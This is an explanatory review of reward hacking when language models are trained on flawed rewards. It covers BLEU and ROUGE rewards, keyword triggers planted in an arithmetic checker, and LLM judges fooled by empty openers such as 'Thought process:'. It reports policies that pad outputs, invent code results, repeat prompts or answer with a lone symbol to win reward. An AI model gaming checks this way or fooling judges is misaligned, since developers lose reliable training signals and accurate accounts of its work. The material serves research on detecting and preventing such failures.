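A blocklist can still be useful if other checks follow it. Suppose a platform receives a million posts a day, of which 1 percent break its rules. A word list matches 40 percent of the bad posts and 0.5 percent of the good ones, which comes to 4,000 bad posts and 4,950 good ones. If the platform deletes every match automatically, more than half of what it deletes breaks no rules. If it sends the matches to a team that can read 50 posts a minute, the team needs about three hours, compared with 333 hours to read all million posts.

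The platform still needs another way to find the 6,000 bad posts that the list missed, such as user reports or a learned model. But the list leaves less work for these slower methods and takes almost no computing power to run. It also keeps working against people who don't try to evade it, as old filter rules did against many spammers. The New York Times also planned to use Perspective as a first layer, to flag comments for its human moderators.

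Platforms can also respond to a match with something milder than deletion. Georgia Tech researchers proposed that Instagram leave the hashtags searchable but show links to organizations that help people with eating disorders, or suggest search terms related to recovery. TikTok's response to "sewer slide" already included a helpline in some cases. If a match is mistaken, the user only sees an unnecessary link. People also have less reason to invent new spellings, because the old ones still work.

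## Word-overlap scores as training rewards

Blocklists and toxicity scores apply the same test to every post, so a disguise that works once often works again. A word-overlap score instead compares each text with a reference, which is an example answer to the same prompt written by a person or another model. Researchers developed these scores to evaluate machine translation and summarization, and later used them as rewards.

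### How BLEU and ROUGE count shared words

BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) mainly measures precision, the share of the output's word sequences that also appear in the reference. It calculates this share for sequences of one, two, three and four words, and combines the results:

BLEU = BP × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

A sequence counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, so repeating a matching word beyond that does not raise the score. BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 if the output is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the reference length and c is the output length. Without it, an output of just four consecutive words copied from the reference would get a perfect score.

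ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) gives more weight to recall, the share of the reference's word sequences that appear in the output. Many researchers report an F1 score that combines recall with precision, as *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) does for machine-written peer reviews. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed.

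Suppose the reference is "The mayor closed the old bridge after engineers found cracks." The table gives the scores of two summaries, with capitals and punctuation ignored.

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors discovered damage, so the city shut the bridge. | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| The mayor closed the old. Bridge after. Found cracks. The. | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

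Nine of the ten words in the broken summary match the reference, which also has ten words, so precision and recall are both 0.9. Seven of its nine word pairs also match, as do five of its eight triples and four of its seven four-word sequences. The product of these fractions is 9/10 × 7/9 × 5/8 × 4/7 = 0.25, and the fourth root of that gives a BLEU score of 0.71. The readable summary shares only three words with the reference, "the" twice and "bridge" once. Even the reference's words in random order would get a ROUGE-1 score of 1.

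Word-overlap scores can also wrongly reject short answers. *Med-U1* (2025), a project on medical reasoning, reports that the answer "6:01" got a BLEU score of 0.01 because the reference gave the ratio 6:1 in a full sentence. The team switched to exact matching combined with ROUGE-L.

### Early results in summarization and translation

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, first trained a network to predict the next word in human-written summaries of news articles. They then continued training with ROUGE-L as the reward. For each article, the network wrote one summary with some randomness and another by always choosing the most probable word. Training made the random summary more probable if it scored higher than the other, and less probable if it scored lower.

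Five people rated each summary of 100 test articles from 1 to 10. The ROUGE scores in the table cover the full test set.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE alone gave the highest overlap scores and the worst summaries. One summary of a motor race ended "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." and scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the word-prediction network's version. Short, broken sentences towards the end were the most common fault. Training probably favoured them because a few extra common words were likely to match something in the reference. Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, but the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length.

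The repair was to train on both objectives at once:

loss = 0.9984 × ROUGE loss + 0.0016 × word-prediction loss

The weights partly compensate for the different sizes of the two losses, so word prediction had more influence than its weight of 0.0016 suggests. Word prediction trained the network to keep giving high probability to complete human-written summaries, which made fragments less likely. The combined training kept about half of the gain in ROUGE-1, and its summaries got the best ratings for readability and relevance.

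The faults of training on ROUGE alone might have been more obvious if the researchers had not blocked the network from repeating any three-word sequence during testing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization* (2019), which used no such block, warns that a pure ROUGE reward may cause repetition and less fluent text.

Google had already combined the two kinds of training for translation. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) used as its reward a variant of BLEU better suited to single sentences, which takes the lower of precision and recall. Training on this reward raised the English-to-French BLEU score of a group of eight models from 40.35 to 41.16. But when people rated 500 translations from 0 to 6, the average fell from 4.46 to 4.44. Google suggested that the sample was too small, that the BLEU gain was too small for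 people to notice, or that BLEU did not match what people value in a translation. It left the reinforcement learning step out of its experiments on production data.

Later work supports the third explanation. *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (2020) compared a system tuned on standard reference translations with one tuned on paraphrased references. The system tuned on paraphrases scored 5.2 BLEU points lower on the standard references, yet people rated its translations higher. Overlap scores can also conflict with each other. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) trained a model with different overlap scores as rewards and found that each reward gave the best result on its own score, but usually worse results on the others. BLEU was the best reward on average.

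### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

These results gave little reason to expect BLEU to work for general instructions, where a good answer can take many forms. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) first checked how often BLEU gave the higher score to the chatbot answer that a user had preferred out of two. With reference answers from five language models, it did so for 74.2 percent of about 900 pairs. Always choosing the longer answer matched the user's preference for 65.1 percent. A reward model with 8 billion parameters reached 76.7 percent, and one with 27 billion reached 75.6 or 77.6 percent (the paper gives both figures).

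The researchers then used BLEU as the reward in GRPO, with eight answers per prompt. They collected 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, from the data for *Tulu 3*, and trained on the 5,000 where the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. People wrote a little under half of the references in the larger set, and language models wrote the rest. The researchers started from versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B that had not had their developers' instruction training. Llama had little ability to respond to instructions, so they first gave it ordinary training on the 50,000 examples.

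As controls, Chang and colleagues trained the models to imitate the references word by word, ran GRPO with the smaller reward model, and gave the Qwen models random rewards. The table shows average scores on four sets of test prompts (MT-Bench, two versions of ArenaHard, and WildBench), judged by a language model.

| Training | Qwen 7B | Qwen 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
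| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Imitation, one pass through the data | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Imitation, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

The random reward was an important control because earlier work had found that Qwen models could improve at mathematics even with random rewards. Here it did little for Qwen 7B and made Qwen 3B worse, so the gains from BLEU came from the reward itself. BLEU did nearly as well as the reward model for Qwen 7B and slightly better for Llama, but it gave Qwen 3B only about 60 percent of the reward model's gain. Imitation with the same number of steps did at least as well as BLEU on the Qwen models, so most of the benefit may have come from having good references.

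Two of the paper's co-authors, who had not set up the comparison, also judged 120 pairs of answers from the Qwen 7B models without knowing which model wrote which answer. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5 percent of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5 percent. These figures include ties, so the second judge preferred the answer from the model trained with a reward model in the remaining 47.5 percent. The test is too small to establish that the two models are equal, but people would have noticed damage like that in the ROUGE-trained summaries.

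On an automatic fact-checking test, the BLEU-trained Qwen 7B scored higher than the one trained with the reward model on two sets of questions, by 2.0 and 3.7 points out of 100, and about the same on a third.

The results depended heavily on the choice of prompts. In smaller runs on 1,000 prompts, Qwen 7B averaged 45.3 after training on the prompts with the lowest initial BLEU scores, 40.7 on random prompts and 33.4 on the easiest prompts, slightly below its starting score of 34.3. Results with the reward model depended less on this choice.

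### Two less favourable comparisons

*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which shares an author with *BLEUBERI*, reports a worse result with ROUGE-L. The team used GRPO to train instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5. With ROUGE-L as the reward, the average rating fell from 3.59 to 3.37 for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 3.21 to 2.62 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. With a small learned reward model instead, the averages rose to 3.98 and 3.74.

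The references may explain much of this. They included answers from Reddit and an older OpenAI model, and imitating them directly lowered both models' ratings even further, to about 2.6. The models seem to have already written better answers than the references before training. In *BLEUBERI*, by contrast, imitation usually helped.

In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) tested the published BLEUBERI models on three chat benchmarks and one creative-writing benchmark. The Llama model averaged 11.6 and the Qwen 7B model 19.7. Models they trained from the same base models, using a learned reward model and no written reasoning, averaged 19.3 and 30.3. The prompts and training settings also differed, so the gap cannot be attributed to BLEU alone. But it suggests that training with a reward model can achieve more than it did in *BLEUBERI*.

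### Possible reasons for BLEU's success

Using a separate reference for each prompt greatly limits how much reward a policy can get from a fixed trigger. Words from the summary about the bridge add almost nothing to the score on a question about world population, whereas a keyword such as "therefore" can pass on every question. The policy has no access to the reference, so to score well across thousands of prompts it has to predict what a good answer to each one would contain. In one example from Chang and colleagues, the task was to give users the world population in 2000 in two languages. The answer with the right figure and a heading for each language had a BLEU score of 0.18, and the other answer scored 0.10.

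This constraint cannot be the whole explanation, because the early summarization and translation systems also had a reference for each text. *BLEUBERI* did not test it directly. A direct test would score each answer against the reference for a different prompt. If the model still improved, it would be learning the references' general style and format. The random reward does not replace this test, because it removes the style along with the content.

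The paper tested references from different sources. In the runs on 1,000 prompts, Qwen 7B averaged 45.3 with the original references, 42.4 with references from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 34.6 with those from Gemini 2.5 Pro, about the same as without training. Gemini is a strong model, but its references averaged 670 tokens, and the policy could write at most 512. Using five references per prompt gave 44.2, no better than using the single original reference.

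Chang and colleagues also credit stronger starting models. This is plausible because a model that already writes fluently produces few broken fragments for the reward to reinforce. The 2017 network, by contrast, had learned only from news summaries. The three models in *BLEUBERI* differ in too many ways to test this explanation, and none was as weak as the early networks. The ROUGE-L results also show that a capable starting model can get worse if the references are poor.

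Ranking answers within a group helps because BLEU scores are hard to compare between prompts. A score of 0.18 may be good for an open question and poor for a simple one, but GRPO only compares the scores of answers to the same question. Comparison within a prompt was not new, however, since the summarization system had compared two summaries of the same article and Google had subtracted the average score of 15 translations of the same sentence. *BLEUBERI* also did not train with BLEU under any other algorithm, so its claim that better algorithms helped remains a conjecture.

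Training may also have stopped before the policy found a way to exploit BLEU. The main runs made one pass through 5,000 prompts, in 1,250 steps, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore longer training. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a model exploited a different similarity reward late in a long run. The model was rewarded for writing critiques similar to human ones, with an F1 score based on a language model's comparisons. It eventually began repeating identical critiques, and its reward for similarity rose while its reward for correct final judgments fell. A penalty for drifting from the starting model might delay such a change, but *BLEUBERI* did not isolate that effect.

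### Padding, word order and hidden references

Work from 2026 shows that small changes to an overlap score can easily bring back the old failures. Before it used F1, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* rewarded recall alone, and the model wrote far too many critiques because each one was another chance to match. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) had the same problem with a model that names the emotions in a video. The scoring ignored synonyms, so the model could list many emotion words without being penalized. The researchers added length penalties, one of which divides the reference's length by the output's, giving 0.25 if the model lists eight words and the reference has two.

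*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) rewards answers for containing important words from a reference. When the reward ignored the order of these words, training failed badly and the model wrote very long answers to cover more of them. When the reward took order into account, using one reference per prompt worked almost as well as using several, with average scores of 30.7 and 31.1. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) counts each distinct word sequence only once, so a model can't raise its reward by repeating one.

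All of these scores rely on a reference that the policy can't see. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) considers a score that measures overlap with the instruction itself. A policy could get full marks on every prompt by copying the instruction instead of answering it. The researchers did not train a model on this score, but they used it to choose among several candidate answers. On two of the four benchmarks, the chosen answers got worse as the number of candidates grew.

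## An experiment with a keyword planted in an arithmetic checker

A keyword can earn the full reward on every prompt, unlike overlap with a hidden reference. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted a keyword in an otherwise correct checker and measured how training affected the model.

The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The model worked through the problem in writing and put its final answer in a box, and a program compared this answer with the correct one. An altered version of the program also accepted any output containing a chosen word, whatever number was in the box. The researchers still had the correct checker, so they could record both the true reward and the training reward at every step.

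The researchers trained two main models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. At each of 500 steps, the model wrote four answers to each of 64 new problems. They chose the problems' difficulty so that both models started at about 20 percent accuracy and reached about 90 percent when trained with the correct checker.

### Random and systematic errors

A verifier makes random errors if the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. For example, it might accept 20 percent of wrong answers at random. A systematic error depends on something else about the question or the output, such as a keyword. The rate of random errors stays the same throughout training, but a policy can learn to produce a keyword, and the verifier then accepts wrong answers more often.

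The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 500 fresh problems after training.

| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Correct checker | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of the correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the correct one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
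| Accepts any output with "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output with "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues call the outcomes delay, plateau and collapse. In a delay, the true reward rises more slowly than with a correct checker but ends up about as high. In a plateau, it rises and then levels off at a lower value. In a collapse, it eventually falls, in this experiment almost to zero. "Certainly" led to a plateau and "python" to a collapse in both models. The pattern was the same when the researchers repeated the runs with three random seeds and with two other training algorithms.

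The checker's random errors mostly delayed learning. The clearest exception was OLMo, which was 13.5 points behind after 500 steps when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. Gupta and Joshi count this as a lower final result, but the experiment does not show whether longer training would have closed the gap.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) explains why random errors usually do so little damage. In its simplified model of GRPO, the direction of learning depends on

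J = share of correct answers that pass − share of wrong answers that pass

If J is positive, correct answers become more common during training, and a smaller J mainly slows this down. If J is zero, training favors neither correct nor wrong answers, and if J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. A checker that passes every correct answer and half of the wrong ones has a J of 0.5, so the model should still learn.

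Real models do not always follow this rule. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that reversed the rewards on some questions. Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0 percent on a mathematics test when 40 percent of the questions had reversed rewards, compared with 75.9 percent when none did. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 percent, although J was still 0.4.

Errors can also come from the answer key. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested this. According to Egashira and colleagues, performance collapsed when the key contained random answers, but wrong answers from another model only reduced the gains. With a random key, a correct answer almost never passes, so J is close to zero.

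J does not explain the "python" result, however. The altered checker never rejected a correct answer, so J could fall to zero but not below it. In the simplified model, training might then stall but should not make the policy worse. But Qwen's accuracy fell from 20.6 percent to 0.6 percent.

### What the models learned along with the word

The models inserted the trigger and also changed the rest of their answers. With "Certainly", a response typically opened with that word and then solved the problem step by step, mostly correctly. With "python", the model wrote something like a Python program and made up its output, because it had no means of running the code. One such response gave −33.054 for the problem above, where the correct answer is 79.637.

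Training reinforces every token in an accepted output, so it also reinforces whatever regularly appears with the trigger. When the trigger was "python", training also reinforced code and invented results.

Once all four answers to a problem contain the trigger, the group provides no training signal. At that point, the "Certainly" model was still solving problems properly, while the "python" model had stopped doing the arithmetic. Without a signal, training could not make the first model more reliable or get the second to do the arithmetic again.

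The "Certainly" version of Qwen kept more of its ability than its plateau of 64.3 percent suggests. When it wrote 16 answers to each problem, at least one was right for 90.0 percent of the problems, compared with 91.0 percent after training with the correct checker. The "python" version reached 4.0 percent. With "Certainly", OLMo lost more than Qwen on this measure, reaching 82.6 percent, compared with 96.2 percent after training with the correct checker.

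The word "python" can have the opposite effect on a different model. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained ten models on mathematics problems, rewarding every answer that contained "python" and no others. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was using code in more than 99 percent of its answers within 20 training steps, and its score on the MATH-500 test rose. Models outside the Qwen2.5-Math family improved little or not at all.

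The difference fits what the models could do before training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65 percent of its answers. It got 61 percent of these right, compared with 28 or 35 percent of the others (the paper gives both figures). OLMo2-7B-SFT got 21 percent right with code and 40 percent without. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gained 21.4 points from random rewards, so its improvement under the "python" reward is weak evidence by itself. But Shao and colleagues also made models begin each answer with a sentence about using Python, without further training. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4 to 64.4 percent and lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8 to 15.2 percent.

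### Conditional advantage

Egashira and colleagues measure how well a trigger goes with correct answers by its conditional advantage, C(t). They score the model's outputs with the correct checker, calculate each output's true advantage within its group, and average this over the outputs that contain the trigger t:

C(t) = (sum of the true advantages of outputs containing t) / (number of outputs containing t)

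Suppose a model writes ten answers to one problem and two are correct. The mean true reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.2) / 0.4 = 2 and each wrong one (0 − 0.2) / 0.4 = −0.5. Five of the answers contain "Certainly", including both correct ones. The conditional advantage of "Certainly" is (2 × 2 − 3 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.5. Three other answers, all wrong, contain "python", so its conditional advantage is −0.5.

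For a single problem, the definition reduces to

C(t) = (pt − p) / √(p(1 − p))

where p is the share of all answers that are correct and pt is the share among answers with the trigger. C(t) is therefore positive if answers with the trigger are correct more often than average. It can be negative even if many of them are correct.

### Frequent and rare phrases

To try more triggers, the researchers used three-word phrases, which tend to occur with a more specific behaviour than single words do. They sampled 10,240 answers from the untrained model and looked for phrases that occurred in 5 to 15 percent of them. They then did a separate training run for each of about 60 phrases. The table shows one example of each combination of frequency and conditional advantage.

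| Trigger | Share of outputs before training | C(t) | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Frequent phrases with a positive C(t) tended to cause a plateau. When the phrase was "add X to the result", the model learned to write it at every addition, which did not interfere with the arithmetic but earned full reward even when the sum was wrong. Frequent phrases with a negative C(t) caused a collapse. When the phrase was "reason step by", which comes from the prompt, the model learned to repeat the prompt over and over instead of answering.

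A rarer phrase with a positive C(t), such as "add the first", could still cause a plateau because it spread along with the correct answers that contained it. Rarer phrases with a negative C(t) did little harm. For example, the model trained with "let me verify" learned to answer correctly and stopped using the phrase.

This last result may seem odd, since every output with "let me verify" earned full reward. A calculation in *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) may explain it. If two responses to a prompt earn the same reward, basic policy-gradient training raises the probability of the more common one faster. Correct answers were probably several times as common as "let me verify" at the start, so they could come to make up most outputs before the phrase spread.

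A phrase also has an advantage over a correct answer, because it works on every problem. Li and colleagues tested this with a tiny model and 64 multiplication problems. Their checker accepted one wrong answer to each problem, so its initial error rate stayed the same while they varied how many problems shared a wrong answer. Before training, about 13 percent of accepted answers were wrong. After training, this fell to 2.5 percent when each problem had a different wrong answer, but averaged 16 percent when all 64 shared one.

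The runs behind that average varied widely: half of the ten ended below the starting level, and one reached 56 percent. But with a learning rate three times as high, the share of wrong answers rose in all ten. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems that shared a wrong answer made almost no difference. An ordinary model uses the same parameters for every problem, so what it learns from a keyword on one problem carries over to the rest.

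Gupta and Joshi write that the drop in accuracy follows the product of C(t) and the trigger's initial frequency. The four phrases in the table do not fit this rule, because "let me verify" has a negative product and the best result. Egashira and colleagues treat C(t) and initial frequency separately. Their "rare" phrases were not very rare, appearing in about one output in 20, and they trained only one model per phrase.

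A trigger that the model never writes has no effect. The instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never produced the trigger "python", and it learned about as well as with the correct checker. With "Certainly" as the trigger, it levelled off well below the base model.

### A lower error rate with a worse outcome

In another version, the checker accepted answers close to the correct one. If the correct answer is 100 and the tolerance is 10 percent, this checker accepts anything between 90 and 110. Almost every output passed by about step 50, and both models reached a plateau.

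The researchers then cut the interval in half, so that in this example only answers from 100 to 110, or only those from 90 to 100, would pass. The new checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models did worse, especially OLMo, and training could now collapse. This is probably because a one-sided interval rewards a consistent bias. If a model's answers are often off by a few units, the most pass the symmetric checker when they center on 100, but when only answers from 100 to 110 are accepted, the most pass when they center on about 105.

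A developer therefore can't use an error rate measured before training to tell which of two checkers is safer. C(t) is more informative, but calculating it requires a suspected trigger and a correct checker.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, predicted outcomes more successfully. They trained models to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action, and compared seven types of flawed verifier with an exact one. Before training, they measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations and whether it tended to score too high. From these measurements and a short trial run, they could predict the type of outcome.

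One of Arunkumar and colleagues' verifiers did not penalize irrelevant reasons, and the model learned to pad its explanations with them. Its training reward reached 0.94 while the true reward fell from 0.73 to 0.67. The damage varied between set-ups, and they could not explain why. Their method also needs an exact verifier to score the test explanations, and most developers who rely on a flawed verifier do not have an exact one.

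### Wrong rejections and the language detector

Systematic wrong rejections did much less damage than systematic wrong acceptances. Egashira and colleagues had the checker reject correct answers that used a common marker for mathematical formulas. The models stopped using the marker and reached 85.2 and 93.0 percent, almost the same as with the correct checker. When the checker instead rejected correct answers without the marker, Qwen again lost almost nothing, but OLMo reached only 84.6 percent.

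In a more extreme version, the checker rejected every answer that the language-detection program langdetect classified as English. At first it rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo kept using English but added repetitive English words that made langdetect misidentify the language. Both models then improved at arithmetic, but later than they would have with a correct checker.

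The models could recover because rejecting a correct answer does not reward wrong ones. A model still has to solve the problem and put the answer in a form that the checker accepts. If no form passes, for instance because the checker rejects every answer in some subject, the model learns nothing from those problems.

The researchers also combined the ban on English with the "Certainly" trigger, with the ban taking priority when both applied. OLMo collapsed completely, but Qwen was only delayed, because it switched to Chinese and so had little occasion to write "Certainly".

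### Using a trusted checker some of the time

A developer may have an accurate checker that is too expensive to use on every answer. To test whether occasional use would help, Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed checker with the correct one at regular intervals. Using the correct checker every 10 steps turned most of the plateaus into delays. With the "python" trigger, training still collapsed, but a little more slowly. Using the correct checker every 2 steps prevented the collapse.

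In most cases the model kept producing the trigger even when its arithmetic recovered. It learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning, which satisfied both checkers. The flawed checker then accepted everything and provided no signal, so only the steps with the correct checker improved the model. If the correct checker runs on one step in 10, only about 50 of the 500 steps help. If it runs on one in 2, the developer pays for this more expensive checker on half of the steps and gets little from the other half.

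### Planted errors and natural ones

The main models were small, but OLMo3-32B showed the same three outcomes in a shorter run of 250 steps. A more serious limitation is that all the experiments used one kind of arithmetic problem and errors the researchers designed. A real verifier may have several weaknesses at once, and these weaknesses may depend on the question as well as the answer.

The planted words also worked every time, whereas a natural trigger might not. When "python" made the checker accept a wrong answer only 80 percent of the time, training no longer collapsed completely. Qwen got worse until about step 100 and then partly recovered. At 50 percent, the models did not exploit the word, and training was only slightly slower than with a correct checker. This makes sense because a correct answer always passes, so it earns more reward on average than a wrong answer with an unreliable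 trigger. Making the trigger less reliable also made the plateau from "Certainly" less severe.

Some triggers always work but are too hard for models to produce reliably. In one test, the checker accepted every output whose length fell within a certain range. The rate of wrong acceptances mostly stayed below 30 percent, and the usual result was a delay. The models exploited this rule more when the range was wide or close to 300 tokens, about the length they would have written anyway.

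Errors in a real test suite did less harm than the planted words. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models to write programs, using either the few original tests for each task or a much larger set. In the main model, the original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points because they passed faulty programs, but the versions trained with the two sets of tests differed by only 0.2 points on new tasks. The share of wrong acceptances did not grow over 400 training steps.

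Zhang found that the untrained models already wrote the same faulty programs, and saw no sign that training had taught them to exploit the tests. A faulty program passes only on its own task, whereas "python" passed on every problem in the arithmetic experiment. Policies have also found general triggers like this that nobody planted, for example in language-model judges.

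## Exact answer matching compared with language-model judges

A fixed trigger such as "python" earns little when a program compares each answer with that problem's key. AIME answers, for example, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A policy that always wrote 204 would pass on about one problem in 1,000 if the answers were evenly spread, so it would have to solve the problems to pass much more often.

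Exact answer matching requires no knowledge of mathematics. A language-model judge can recognize a correct answer in an unfamiliar form, but many judges also accept outputs that contain no answer.

### Correct answers that the rules miss

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used programs that compare mathematical answers with a key. They had several language models answer problems from four collections used in reinforcement learning, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to decide which of 8,000 answers matched the key. Two people who checked 1,000 answers nearly always agreed with GPT-4o.

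On answers from a strong reasoning model, each program's precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct) averaged over 99 percent. The table shows each program's recall, the share of correct answers that it accepted.

| Program | Main method | Average of four mathematics collections | Most difficult of the four | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | Compares strings | 86% | 78% | 35% |
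| Qwen-Math | Interprets mathematical notation | 92% | 86% | 58% |
| HuggingFace | Interprets mathematical notation | 93% | 88% | 47% |

The plain string match rejected one in seven correct mathematical answers. The other two programs rejected about half as many, but they still had trouble when two answers were equivalent only in the context of the question. In one problem, the key gave an angle as π/4, and the rules rejected the model's answer of 45°.

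Recall was also lower for stronger models. The HuggingFace program accepted an average of 92 percent of correct answers from two reasoning models, and a larger share from weaker models. Huang and colleagues explain that stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers are more difficult to match. They compared finished models, not one model at different stages of training, but recall should also fall as a policy improves during training.

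### Adding a judge for rejected answers

Nearly all the programs' errors were rejections of correct answers, so Huang and colleagues built a hybrid verifier. The HuggingFace program checks each answer first, and a language-model judge checks only the answers the program rejects. An answer earns the reward if either accepts it. The judge was a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and no special training for the task.

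They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B and averaged its scores on six mathematics tests. The average rose from 41.0 before training to 55.0 with the program alone and 57.3 with the hybrid verifier. The judge increased training time by about a quarter, but training longer with the program alone did not close the gap.

A hybrid that used general-verifier, a judge trained to check answers, scored 57.0. It also beat the program alone by 60.6 to 58.7 on a second mathematics collection and by 45.0 to 41.4 on science questions. These scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so all of them are probably inflated, but the gain appeared on all three collections.

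Wrong rejections did little lasting damage in the earlier arithmetic experiment, where the models could switch to a format that always passed. Here the accepted format may depend on the answer key, which the policy does not have access to. For example, one key might give an angle in radians and another in degrees. This may be why the policy could not make up the loss on its own.

### A better judge that failed in training

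A hybrid verifier accepts every wrong answer that its judge accepts. Huang and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to improve their 1.5-billion-parameter judge by fine-tuning it on about 20,000 of its own evaluations that agreed with GPT-4o. On answers that the HuggingFace program had rejected, the judge's precision rose from 68 to 73 percent and its recall from 49 to 62 percent.

In reinforcement learning, however, the improved judge gave worse results than the original. After about 450 steps, the training reward jumped, and the reward assigned by GPT-4o later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as "{", or with a long string of random characters.

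In one case the answer key was 0.3. The judge treated the policy's answer as the set {0.3}, although the judge had supplied that number itself, and accepted it as equivalent to the key. The best checkpoint from this run averaged 55.6, barely better than with the program alone. On the science questions, the policy trained with this judge scored 35.9, down from 36.4 before training.

The accuracy test did not reveal this weakness because it used real attempts at the problems. Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of fake answer on 471 problems. The fine-tuned judge accepted 18.8 percent of the fake answers on average, up from 12.3 percent before fine-tuning. General-verifier accepted 7.7 percent, and a model called xVerify-3B accepted 0.4 percent.

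Huang and colleagues class xVerify as a discriminative verifier, which gives its verdict directly. The other judges were generative verifiers, which write out their reasoning first. When they put xVerify in the hybrid, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the reward according to GPT-4o. The policy scored 21.7 on the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 20.4 when trained with the best of the other verifiers. These results are encouraging, but the reported run lasted only about 100 steps beyond the point where the policy had begun to exploit the fine-tuned judge.

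They suggest two reasons for xVerify's robustness. The verifier gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, so a fake answer has no written reasoning to misdirect. Training only on verdicts may also teach a model to ignore irrelevant features of an answer.

### Judges that accepted "Thought process:"

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a similar problem when one of their training runs failed. Their policy was also Qwen2.5-7B, and the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged its responses against reference answers. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens during training.

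They then gave the policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94 percent of them with only "Thought Process:" and another 3 percent with only "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90 percent of the responses as correct.

Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges with ten such openers and punctuation marks, using each as a fake response to questions from five sets. The judges saw the question, the reference answer and the fake response. General-purpose judges had instructions to answer "no" if a solution was unclear or incomplete. The table shows how often the judges accepted four of the ten responses on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and their average acceptance rate over all ten responses and all five sets.

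| Judge | Blank space | ":" | "Thought process:" | "Solution" | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 92.4% | 91.7% | 88.7% | 88.5% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.0% | 86.6% | 87.8% | 88.6% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.8% | 29.6% | 24.2% | 31.0% | 12.6% |
| GPT-4o | 29.0% | 10.0% | 22.3% | 35.9% | 14.6% |
| OpenAI o1 | 8.5% | 6.4% | 10.8% | 9.9% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.7% | 53.6% | 23.8% | 32.2% | 12.4% |
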